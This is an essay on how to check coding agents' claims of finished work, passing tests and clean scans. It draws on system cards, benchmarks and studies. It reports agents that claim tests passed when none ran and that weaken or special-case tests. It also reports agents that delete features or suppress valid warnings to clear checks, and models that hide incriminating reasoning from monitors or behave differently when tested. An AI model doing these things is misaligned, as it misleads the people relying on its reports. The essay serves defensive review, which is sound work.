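Developers report the largest improvements in system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the agency Digital Applied to Anthropic's card for those models, cites a test of how honestly models summarize code. Fable 5's summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

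OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. One test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading final responses, including false reports of completed actions and verification. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable, and Sol's responses omitted this ten times as often as Astra's.

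OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, generating a new final turn with each model. A monitor then rated the severity of misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Overclaiming success and overstating confidence usually get low ratings.

| Result of the replay | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |

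Lower-severity flags fell by 30% and serious ones by 53%. The flags cover all kinds of misaligned behavior, but the categories that fell included deception and concealed uncertainty.

Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol.

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small repositories. Each repository offered a correct solution and a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check distinguished them. In 12 runs, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice. Parikh also compared final messages with the command logs, looking for claims that tests passed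 when none had run, unmentioned destructive commands, and edits with almost no explanation. Most combinations did none of these in 18 runs, while Claude Code did one of them in two runs and Gemini CLI in five.

There is also evidence that agents' admissions are reliable. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records of the work. The tasks were very hard. When agents built a complete system from scratch, the best model averaged 19.1 out of 100 on unseen cases.

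| What the final report stated | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| The work is complete | 40 | 9 |
| The work is partial or failed | 21 | 0 |

If both kinds of report were equally likely to be wrong, there would be a less than 2% chance of all nine contradictions falling among the completion reports. The sample is small, though, and finding no contradictions in 21 admissions is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%. An admission can also give the wrong reason. Greenblatt saw agents declare a result impossible without clear grounds. Even so, an agent's admission that it did not run the scanner deserves more trust than its claim that the scan is clean.

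### Reasons to discount the improvement

The gains might look smaller against other comparison models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports METR's finding about OpenAI's baseline model. Cheating is different from misreporting, but a fourfold improvement over Sol may be a smaller improvement over the model before it. Sonnet 4.6 belongs to a cheaper line than Fable 5, so the gap between them probably reflects that difference as well as a few months of progress.

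Anthropic's progress has also been uneven. Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 on its broader tests of behavior. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts Mythos 5.1 ahead of Mythos 5 but slightly below Opus 5. In real sessions, developers' complaints of all kinds became rarer, but a larger share of them were about misreporting.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

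Another weakness of OpenAI's replay is that flags may have fallen partly because the monitor had less evidence to go on. It judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. The tests of final responses should be less affected, because the false statement is in the response itself. Before Astra's release, METR similarly thought it might become *more* concerned if later models showed far fewer problems, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

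Outsiders cannot always check the developers' figures. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026) that the Astra card gave "barely any details" about one internal test of factual accuracy, not even the number of questions.

The independent results are also limited. Finding no shortcuts in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%, and Parikh used small repositories with one-line instructions, where one would expect few misreports. Some combinations of model and harness did much worse when the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex complied without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, while Claude Code never did this. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies in one harness and all six in another, so a rate published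 for a model may not hold in a different harness.

My reading of all this would be too generous if it stopped at rates.

If the rate of misreporting falls to a quarter of what it was but a team's agents write four times as much code, the team will see as many misreports as before.

### Error, unsupported confidence and knowing misstatement

A false comment in a pull request, such as "user input never reaches this query," could have three causes.

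| Source of the false comment | What the agent did | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Traced the callers but missed one | A real search with a gap in it |
| Unsupported confidence | Never traced the callers | No search |
| Knowing misstatement | Found a route for user input and wrote the comment anyway | The route, before the comment |

Errors are the hardest to find in a transcript because the agent's account of its work can be accurate. In tests by Wang and colleagues, eleven of the agents' systems scored at least 90 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. An agent could truthfully report that its system worked on the samples, even though it failed on nearly everything else. Wang and colleagues therefore did not count failing the hidden cases alone as a misreport.

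Unsupported confidence is much easier to see in a transcript. In four of the six contradicted reports on systems built from scratch, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both sample cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, describes the same behavior in Mythos 5, which skipped checks that required almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

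Showing that an agent knew its report was false is much harder. The contradicting evidence may have been in its context, but a model can overlook what it has read. Greenblatt found that agents that had claimed to be finished would typically admit they weren't when asked whether they had completed the full instructions. The information was therefore available, but this doesn't show that the model was using it when it wrote the report. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously intentional lie, though the post calls the false checklist sentence "clearly a lie."

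Asking the agent doesn't settle whether it knew it was cheating either. In AISI's tests, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The best evidence that a model knew comes from its written reasoning. In some cases, AISI saw a model consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead, but the models often did not reason about the cheating at all.

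Models can also knowingly make false statements because someone told them to. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that tell it to assert things it knows to be false. A standing instruction to end every pull request with "security review completed" could lead a model to claim a review it knows it didn't do, even if the instruction's author didn't intend that. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception by Mythos 5.1.

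The cause of a false comment about the query affects which checks will work, though it makes little difference to someone reading the comment, since the vulnerability and the wording are the same in each case. Comparing the comment with the transcript can expose the last two kinds of falsehood but will usually miss an honest error, so someone or something other than the agent has to trace the callers again. Even an agent that never misreported its work would need that check. An admission needs much less scrutiny, because if an agent reports that it did not trace the callers and the reader wrongly believes it, the only harm is one unnecessary search.

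## Checking a claim that tests or scans passed

"All 212 tests pass, scan clean" is easier to check than most attestations because a reviewer can usually run the commands again. Checking it takes five steps: finding the command and its exit code, confirming which version of the code it ran on, rerunning it where the agent can't interfere, reading the changes to the tests, and working out what a pass establishes. The first four steps can show that the claim is false. The fifth is needed even if the claim is true, because insecure code can pass every test a project has.

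### Find the command and its exit code

When a command finishes, it returns an exit code, which is conventionally zero for success and any other number for failure. CI normally determines whether a step passed from this code, not from the text on the screen. A reviewer with the transcript should find the last run of each command that the report relies on, then read the full command, its exit code and its complete output. If the report mentions a scan that isn't in the transcript, the reviewer can reject that claim without checking further.

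The complete output matters because agents often filter it to keep long logs out of their prompts. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran Biome, a program that checks JavaScript code for errors and inconsistent formatting, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked." This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." After seeing that line and two other successful checks, the agent reported "All clean." But the line shows only that Biome checked 236 files and changed none of them. Biome can print it even when it has found problems, and a later run did find a formatting error.

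A filter can hide the exit code too. Here is a command of the same general form:

```sh
npx biome check . | grep "Checked"
```

The vertical bar sends Biome's output to `grep`, which keeps the lines that contain the given word. By default, the shell then returns `grep`'s exit code and drops Biome's. `grep` returns zero, which signals success, if it finds the word, even if Biome found fifty errors. Ending a command with `|| true` or running Bandit with its `--exit-zero` option has the same effect.

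Even without a filter, a reassuring result doesn't prove that any test ran. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a helper script for coding agents that could finish with "all tests clean" when npm, the program it used to start the tests, was missing. In another case, turning on an option to list successful checks changed a failing C++ test program's exit code from 1 to 0, which signals success. The number of tests is a useful cross-check. If the report gives 212 tests and the log shows none, or if last week's run had 230, someone should find out why.

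Gao records three outcomes: PASS, FAIL, and UNKNOWN for runs that broke down before reaching the test. One agent was trying to repair Django, a Python web framework, and its edit used a name it had forgotten to import. The test runner called the edited function at startup and crashed before reaching either test suite. The agent reported the bug as fixed anyway. When Gao let the runner start with the original function and then restored the agent's version, the tests for the bug ran and failed.

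### Confirm the version it ran on

The agent in the earlier export example ran its full test suite and then edited the file again, so the result applied to an earlier version of the code. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the commit identifier in the test log with the latest commit in the pull request. If they differ, the result doesn't count, however small the later edit was.

A matching identifier isn't enough if the agent ran the tests on its own machine, because the folder may have held uncommitted edits. Running `git status` just before the tests lists any such edits. Under Gao's stricter rule, a repair counts as supported only if the latest pass for each required check carries a digest of the final source. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the files, and it changes if any character in them changes.

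The same problem arises outside testing. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix to a live service, saw a healthy status and reported that production was "deployed and healthy." But the status listed an older commit. The old process was still running, and the new build had not started.

The record of a scan needs to include the version of the scanner and its rules as well as the version of the code. A dependency scanner, for example, compares a project's packages with a list of known vulnerabilities, so an unchanged project can pass one scan and fail another a few days later if the list changes.

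### Rerun it where the agent can't interfere

The first two steps establish what the agent's own run showed. A fresh run makes most of that unnecessary, because the reviewer can rely on the new result instead of the agent's claim. This only works if the agent cannot influence the new run.

Two recent benchmarks test an agent's code outside the environment where the agent worked. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Once the container has stopped, a program outside it copies the files and runs the tests in a new container. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) copies only the files that the agent had permission to edit. The new container supplies everything else, and a build script that the researchers fixed in advance rebuilds the project. An agent would gain nothing by altering the test runner or a cached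 library, because those changes would not be copied.

A team can get fairly close to this with ordinary CI, mainly by taking the settings from the main branch instead of the pull request. These settings include the CI configuration, the scanner's rules and excluded folders, and the scripts that start the tests. Some of them look like ordinary project files. In a Python project, `conftest.py` sits among the tests and can change which of them run. In a JavaScript project, `npm test` runs whatever command `package.json` specifies. If a pull request needs to change one of these files, a person should approve that change separately.

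The environment where the tests are rerun should contain no passwords or signing keys, because the tests run code that the agent wrote. The CI service can sign the result afterwards to protect it from alteration, but signing doesn't improve the tests. Rerunning a scan also doesn't reveal findings that are suppressed in the source code, because the same suppressions apply to the new scan.

The rerun should include tests from earlier tasks as well as those for the current change. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) follows agents through sequences of three changes. When agents built on their own earlier work, at most 24% of the sequences stayed fully resolved throughout, though some of the others failed because a change didn't pass its own tests. The agents couldn't see the tests from earlier tasks, so they couldn't tell when they had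 broken something. Whether the earlier tests still passed predicted when an earlier change would hinder the next task, while structural measures of the code didn't. Old tests are therefore a better safeguard for later work than a review of the code's style.

### Read the changes to the tests

If the agent has deleted or weakened tests, a rerun in a clean environment will pass too. A reviewer can find such an edit by running the new code twice, first with the test files from the main branch and then with those from the pull request. If an old test fails and its edited version passes, the pass depends on the edit, and someone has to decide whether the edit was justified. It often is, because changing what the program should do requires changing the tests.

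The edit may be very small:

```diff
- assert response.status_code == 403
+ assert response.status_code in (200, 403)
```

A web server answers 403 when it refuses a request and 200 when it grants one. Suppose that before the edit, this test checked that ordinary users could not open an administrator's page. After the edit, it passes whether or not they can open it. The test keeps its name and still counts as one of the 212.

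Changes to existing tests deserve closer reading than new tests. Milanese et al. (2026) point out in *Testing with Coding Agents* that adding a test is largely self-contained, while modifying or deleting one requires understanding what it checks and why that should change. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) found that agents modified existing tests in 1,500 of 4,882 pull requests. In one small group of Java pull requests, where the test changes did nothing to cover the new code, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31.

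New tests can also be weak because they use *mocks*, which are stand-ins for parts of a program. A mock payment service, for instance, lets developers test a shop without charging a real credit card. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits that touch tests add mocks, compared with 26% of other developers'. Many of these mocks are probably reasonable. But a test that replaces the permission service with a mock that always grants access can't detect a missing permission check.

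An agent can also leave the tests unchanged and write code just to pass them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often agents take shortcuts like this. It alters tests so that they contradict the written specification, for example by requiring a prime-number function to reject 7. No correct program can pass these tests, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems.

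Ghosh tried newer models on the short problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), while Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass relied on special-case code, such as code that returned a wrong answer only for the input in the altered test. None of the agents left an edited test behind, so a reviewer who read only the test files would have found nothing. These rates don't apply to everyday work, where an agent can usually pass the tests without cheating.

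Rates of unearned passes also differ a great deal between neighboring versions of a model. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of such passes, recorded violations on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, in 71 of 104 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The counts were 36 of 49 for Claude Fable 5 and 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1. A team that changes models shouldn't assume that the previous model's rate still holds.

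Restricting agents' access to the tests reduces cheating. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code that treated the tests as special cases. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks.

### Work out what a pass establishes

A true claim that "all tests pass" can still mislead, even if the tests ran in a clean environment on the right version and nobody weakened them. The tests may never have run the new code, or may have run it without checking the property the reader cares about.

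Dipongkor and colleagues measured how often tests reach the new code at all. They used *diff coverage*:

$$\text{diff coverage} = \frac{\text{added lines that a test ran}}{\text{all added lines that could run}}$$

If an agent adds 40 such lines and the tests run 10 of them, diff coverage is 25%. In merged pull requests by agents, the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines, so they would have passed with almost any code there.

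About half of the agents' pull requests that changed program code (50.4%) had no test changes. Where agents did change the tests, average coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, but coverage improved in only 22.5% of the Python pull requests. In most of the others, the agent had added tests that didn't run the lines it had changed. The Java figures come from only 10 repositories and the Python figures from 34, because the researchers needed projects they could build and measure.

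Coverage was weakest in error handling. Tests missed 81.0% of the new lines in Python's error-handling blocks and 86.0% in Java's, though the Java sample had only 43 such lines. This matters for security because error handling often determines what happens when a safeguard fails. For example, if the code lets users in when a login service doesn't respond, a test in which the service always responds won't reveal the flaw.

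A test can also run a line without checking what it does. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models from late 2025 on 500 programming tasks. The models' test files printed values more often than they compared them with an expected result. A script that only prints values exits with zero unless it crashes, even if the values are wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for 83% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 for 0.6%, yet they solved nearly the same share (74.4% and 71.8%). Asking models to write more or fewer tests didn't significantly change how many tasks they solved. An agent's statement that it added tests is therefore weak evidence that its code works.

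Even a human-written test with a proper comparison can pass for the wrong reason, as one of Gao's Django cases shows. Programs often hold text back before displaying it, and calling `flush()` should push it out immediately. On one Django object, `flush()` didn't do this. An agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, left `flush()` broken and made every write push its text out instead. The project's own test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether a push happened at any point, so the writes alone made it pass. When Gao cleared the record of earlier pushes just before the `flush()` call, the agent's version failed. The agent's version also crashed with outputs that accept text but have no flush function, which had worked before.

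Security tests can be much easier to fool than that. Wu and colleagues took most of their vulnerabilities from an existing collection, CVE-Factory, which came with ready-made tests. Five security experts found that many of these tests inspected the source text without running the program, and that particular comments were sometimes enough to pass them. A test of this kind might look like this:

```python
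def test_output_is_escaped():
    assert "escape_html(" in open("views.py").read()
```

The comment `# escape_html() is not needed here` would satisfy it.

The experts rewrote the tests so that each security test attacks the running program. They accepted a test suite only if its security test failed on the vulnerable code and passed on the fixed code. As a control, the researchers pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required the security tests to fail on that version too. A reviewer can apply the simplest part of this method by removing the security fix and rerunning the test, which is evidence for the fix only if it now fails.

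But "all tests pass" usually refers mainly to functional tests, which check that features work. Wu and colleagues gave six models specifications that never mentioned security. Their programs passed the hidden functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests in only 25.1% of tasks. The researchers chose difficult cases based on real vulnerabilities, so ordinary code would probably do better. Still, passing functional tests is a poor guide to security. Security tests alone are not enough either, because a program that does nothing passes all of them.

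Agents also make errors of scope. Gao asked two models to interpret the results of 16 checks, sometimes with part of the record missing. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but more than a fifth of the answers containing them were faulty in other ways. Sixteen got the underlying facts wrong, and another 11 claimed more than the check supported. A reader who confirms that a check passed still has to verify the rest of the agent's answer.

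### Use tests that the agent didn't write

If the agent's tests might have missed something, another party can write more from the same specification. One use for these is to measure the evaluation gap between visible and hidden tests. A small pilot by Sion and April gives an example. On ten short programming tasks, all ten of the agent's programs passed the visible tests and nine passed the hidden tests:

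$$\Delta_{eval} = \frac{10}{10} - \frac{9}{10} = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

The gap was zero on ten tasks from another set. But the single failure came from a hidden test that required a particular result for a negative number, a case the specification didn't cover. A gap is a reason to read the hidden tests that failed, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent cheated or misunderstood anything.

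In the main experiment, which used 46 seeded faults, a fresh context helped the verifier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the three services in Python, five times each, and wrote its own tests for them. A second instance of the same model, which had not seen the builder's conversation or tests, then wrote its own tests, first from the specification alone and later with access to the code. GPT-5.5 wrote a third set in the same way. Sion and April ran all the tests on the faulty versions of the services. Each fault was one small edit to a correct program, chosen so that the visible tests still passed.

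| Service | Seeded faults | Found by builder's tests | Found by same model, fresh context | Found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 14 | 77.1% | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Room booking | 17 | 84.7% | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| Equipment loans | 15 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| All | 46 | 85.1% | 95.4% | 85.1% |

The fresh verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they did equally well on the other 34. Where they differed, the builder had usually written the feature correctly but not tested it. For example, the payment service uses a key to recognize a repeated request, so it doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties the key to the user. One seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again before retrying could be charged twice. The builder's tests had ten chances to find this fault or a similar one in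 the document lists and never did, while the fresh verifier's tests found them six times.

Most of the benefit came before the verifier saw any code. Tests it wrote from the specification alone found 90.6% of the faults. Working from the specification also exposed ambiguities, and 91.1% of the runs produced at least one open question.

The GPT-5.5 result compares only two models, and GPT-5.5 may be worse at writing such tests. The comparison doesn't rule out that a different provider's model could help.

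The fresh verifier scored better, but its extra tests prevented no actual failure. The builder's programs were all correct and passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs, so the evaluation gap was zero and the only faults to find were the ones Sion and April had planted. The extra tests would be useful for catching a later edit that broke something, but they used about 126,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers bill for models) per run.

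If a team had also used the extra tests as an automatic gate, releasing a program only when all of the fresh verifier's tests passed, it would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' own harness, which called some tests without the list of inputs they needed, so those tests crashed on every program. They made up 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. The defect was discovered because the builder rejected the feedback, explaining that the tests were failing for lack of arguments.

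With the harness corrected, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. Excluding every test that also failed on a known correct program reduced this to 2, but a team doing real work has no such program to compare with, so 8 is the more realistic figure. A low error rate per test is enough to cause this. About 0.7% of the fresh verifier's tests demanded the wrong behavior. If errors at that rate were independent, a suite of 100 tests would contain at least one about half the time:

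$$1 - 0.993^{100} \approx 0.50$$

When one of these new tests fails, a person should therefore check the specification before the failure blocks a release. A test that crashes before it reaches the code belongs in Gao's UNKNOWN category, and the harness's maintainer should repair it before anyone counts it for or against the program.

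## Checking annotations and comments in the source code

Some attestations in source code change what the checking tools do. A suppression comment makes a scanner skip a warning, so a scan can report nothing even when it runs on the right commit and a clean machine. An assumption in a proof makes a verifier accept a statement that nobody has proved. Compilers ignore safety comments, but a reviewer, whether a person or a model, may accept a risky line because of one.

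### What a suppression silences

Suppressions differ mostly in how much code they cover.

| Annotation | Tool | What it silences |
|---|---|---|
| `# nosec B602` | Bandit | One rule on that line |
| `# nosec` | Bandit | Every rule on that line |
| `// NOSONAR` | SonarQube | Every rule on that line |
| `@SuppressWarnings("java:S2077")` | SonarQube | One rule throughout the method or class below it |
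| `// @ts-expect-error` | TypeScript compiler | Type errors on the next line |
| `// @ts-nocheck` | TypeScript compiler | Type errors in the whole file |

A broad suppression can hide problems that later code introduces. SonarQube's rule S2077 warns about database queries that a program assembles from pieces of text. Suppose an agent suppresses the rule for a whole class because the one query there uses only fixed strings. Six months later, another agent adds a method to the class that puts a customer's search term into a query. SonarQube does not flag the new query, and the second agent's pull request contains no new suppression for a reviewer to notice.

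In ordinary projects, comments that suppress static analysis warnings sometimes hide later warnings too. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, traced 1,537 suppressions through the histories of ten Python projects. They found 59 cases in which a suppression had probably hidden later warnings by accident, at least 184 warnings in all. About half of the suppressions (50.8%) silenced nothing, often because someone had fixed the code and left the comment behind. Six of these later hid a new warning.

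### Listing suppressions and scanning without them

Listing the suppressions that a change adds takes one command:

```sh
git diff main...HEAD |
  grep -E '^\+.*(nosec|NOSONAR|SuppressWarnings|@ts-(nocheck|ignore|expect-error))'
```

The first line prints what the branch has changed since it split from the main code. The second keeps the added lines that contain one of the listed words. A team would add the markers of its own tools to the list. It should also check changes to the scanners' configuration files, which can switch off a rule for the whole project.

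The list misses old suppressions that cover new code, as in the database example. To find those, someone has to scan again with suppressions ignored. Bandit has an option for this:

```sh
bandit -r src --ignore-nosec
```

Any warning that appears in this scan but not in the normal one was hidden by a comment. Running the same pair of scans on the main branch shows which of the hidden warnings are new. The comparison has to allow for shifted line numbers, since adding ten lines at the top of a file moves every warning below them. ESLint, a scanner for JavaScript, has a similar option called `--no-inline-config`. For tools without such an option, a script can delete the annotations from a temporary copy of the project and scan that.

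The rescan shows what a suppression hides, but not whether the warning matters. To judge that for the `# nosec B602` comment on a line that passes `cmd` to the shell, a reviewer has to trace where `cmd` comes from. If part of it is a customer's file name, the reviewer can submit a file named `a.csv; touch /tmp/proof` and then look for `/tmp/proof`. If `/tmp/proof` exists, the shell ran the customer's text as a command and the suppression was wrong. If it doesn't, the test has ruled out only one form of attack through one route.

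Some tools make stale suppressions easier to catch. TypeScript reports an error when a `@ts-expect-error` comment has nothing to silence, and JetBrains' *Redundant suppression* describes a check for the same problem in the company's code editors. *AgenticTyper* (2026) offers a good convention for using these comments. Its agents add types to old JavaScript projects and insert `@ts-expect-error` where they cannot resolve an error without changing what the program does. If the error is a real bug, the comment marks it for human review. Readers risk little by believing such a comment, because it points out a problem rather than dismissing one.

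### How common suppressions are, and why projects need them

Nobody appears to have published a count of suppressions in agents' commits. A related study, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests by agents and humans for eight classes of risky pattern, such as hardcoded passwords, but not for suppressions. It found at least one pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'.

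Hu and colleagues counted 7,357 suppressions of one scanner, Pylint, in 46 Python projects with 6.7 million lines of code, or about one per 900 lines. A team could compare the number of suppressions per thousand lines in its agents' commits with the number in its own older code, which would be a better baseline than other teams' projects.

A high count wouldn't prove that the agents were hiding anything, because scanners raise false alarms. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) gives an example from a Java game server. SonarQube warned that a private field was unused and recommended removing it, but the Lombok library was generating code that used the field, so removing it would have broken the program. A later version of SonarQube recognizes this case. In another project, SonarQube warned that the function `compareNewerIsGreater` passed two arguments in reverse order. The function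 deliberately swapped them when calling `compareNewerIsLower` to reverse the comparison. An agent that must clear every warning and may never suppress one would have to break code like this or rewrite it awkwardly.

It is less clear how many suppressions have such a good excuse. Hu and colleagues list false alarms among the common reasons for suppressing a warning, along with misleading messages and badly configured scanners. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied 1,425 Java projects and found that false alarms accounted for only a minor share of suppressions, while a significant number put off work that the code needed. The two teams studied different languages and tools. Most of the warnings in such studies concern style or maintenance, so we can't infer much from either result about how often a suppressed *security* warning is a false alarm.

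### Letting an agent decide that a warning is false

CodeCureAgent, built by Joos and colleagues, automates the decision to fix or suppress SonarQube warnings, taking them one at a time. A first agent reads the rule's documentation, looks through the code and assesses whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking anything. If it judges the warning valid, a second agent repairs the code. If it judges the warning false, the second agent suppresses it, preferably with a `// NOSONAR` comment on a single line.

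A program then checks the result by building the project, scanning it again and running the tests. This is a useful filter for repairs but close to meaningless for suppressions. A suppression comment removes the warning and can't break the build or the tests, so 303 of the 304 suppressions passed.

One of the researchers then inspected the results for 291 warnings, each from a different rule.

| The agent's verdict | Inspected | Verdict correct |
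|---|---|---|
| Valid warning | 191 | 186 (97.4%) |
| False alarm | 100 | 81 (81.0%) |
| Both | 291 | 267 (91.8%) |

For somebody looking at a suppression, the relevant result is the 19 valid warnings the agent silenced in 100 attempts, not the overall figure of 91.8%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 28%. Of the 24 wrong verdicts of both kinds, the agent had ignored available evidence in 11 and lacked evidence in 11.

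Joos and colleagues regard wrongly suppressing a warning as the milder error, since it leaves the program's behavior unchanged. That seems right for warnings about naming conventions, but wrongly suppressing a security warning is the worse error, because the vulnerability remains and won't appear in the next scan.

These numbers come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and current models would probably do better. It is hard to guess how much better they would do on security, because only 31 of the 1,000 warnings in the full experiment concerned it. The system worked as intended on one of these. SonarQube warned that a program unpacked archive files without any limit, which left it open to a "zip bomb," a small file that expands until it exhausts the machine's resources. The agent judged the warning valid and added limits. Two tests then failed because their archives exceeded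 the new limit on compression, so the agent raised that limit until they passed. The final limit may be sensible, but the tests show only that it is high enough for ordinary files, so someone should also test it on a zip bomb.

### Clearing a warning by deleting the code

An agent can also clear a warning by removing the code that caused it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often this happens. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, for example by importing code from a forbidden part of the program. Three Claude models tried to repair each pull request five times, first with only an instruction to review the change and fix any problems, and then with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker.

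When the agent was given CodeAssure's findings, the share of runs in which it repaired the defect and the code still compiled rose from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and from 45% to 93% for the largest, Fable 5.1. A large gain is unsurprising, because CodeAssure had each project's rules in its settings, while an agent working alone had to work them out. The results that favor CodeAssure also need independent confirmation, because Wynter is affiliated with the company that develops it, and the team that built it also built the program that scored the repairs.

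The deletions are more interesting here. The finding that agents delete code when working alone does not make the checker look better. The table shows how many of 125 runs cleared the defect by removing the new feature, usually by deleting a file the pull request had added.

| Model | Working alone | With findings, no deletion check | With findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
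| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Telling the agent exactly what was wrong did not reliably stop it from deleting the feature, but telling it that the deletion was also a problem mostly did. Using a more capable model didn't help, since Fable working alone deleted the most.

The deletion check looked only for missing or emptied files. In 21 of the 202 Python repairs that Wynter examined further, the agent kept the file but removed what the pull request had added to it, such as a validator that rejects malformed input. Without the validator, the code satisfied the layering rule and passed the scan, but nothing validated the input any more. The repair would have made a ticked box reading "All user input is validated" false.

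To catch this, a reviewer should compare the code just before and just after the agent's repair. A diff against the main branch may not show the deletion. If one commit in a pull request adds a file and a later commit deletes it, the file is in neither the main branch nor the final version.

### Safety comments in Rust

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array. The compiler can't check some low-level operations, so Rust allows them only inside a block marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for their safety. By convention, a comment starting with `SAFETY:` explains why the operation is safe. Clippy, Rust's standard linter, can require such a comment on every unsafe block, but it accepts any text as the explanation.

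Here is a function that returns the byte at position `i`, or zero if there is no such position:

```rust
pub fn byte_at(buf: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    if i > buf.len() {
        return 0;
    }
    // SAFETY: i is in range, checked above.
    unsafe { *buf.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

The comment is false. Positions start at zero, so an array of eight bytes has positions 0 to 7. When `i` is 8, the condition `8 > 8` is false, so the function continues and `get_unchecked` reads the byte after the end of the array. That byte could belong to a password or a key. The mistake is easy to miss because the check mentioned in the comment does exist. Tests with positions 0, 3 and 100 would all pass.

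A tool called Kani can refute the comment. Kani is a model checker, which means that it examines all possible inputs up to some bound instead of trying a few examples. It needs a small function, called a harness, that describes those inputs:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn check_byte_at() {
    let data: [u8; 8] = kani::any();
    let i: usize = kani::any();
    byte_at(&data, i);
}
```

`kani::any()` stands for every value of its type, so the check covers all arrays of eight bytes and every possible `i`. Kani converts the program into a logical formula and searches for values that lead to an illegal memory access. It finds that `i = 8` does. If the programmer changes `>` to `>=`, the check passes and the comment becomes true.

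The pass covers only arrays of eight bytes. This limit hardly matters for `byte_at`, which handles every length the same way, but it matters for code with loops. For example, a harness for Rust's `strlen`, which measures the length of a piece of text, might cover text of up to 32 bytes, and it would miss a flaw that first appears at byte 33.

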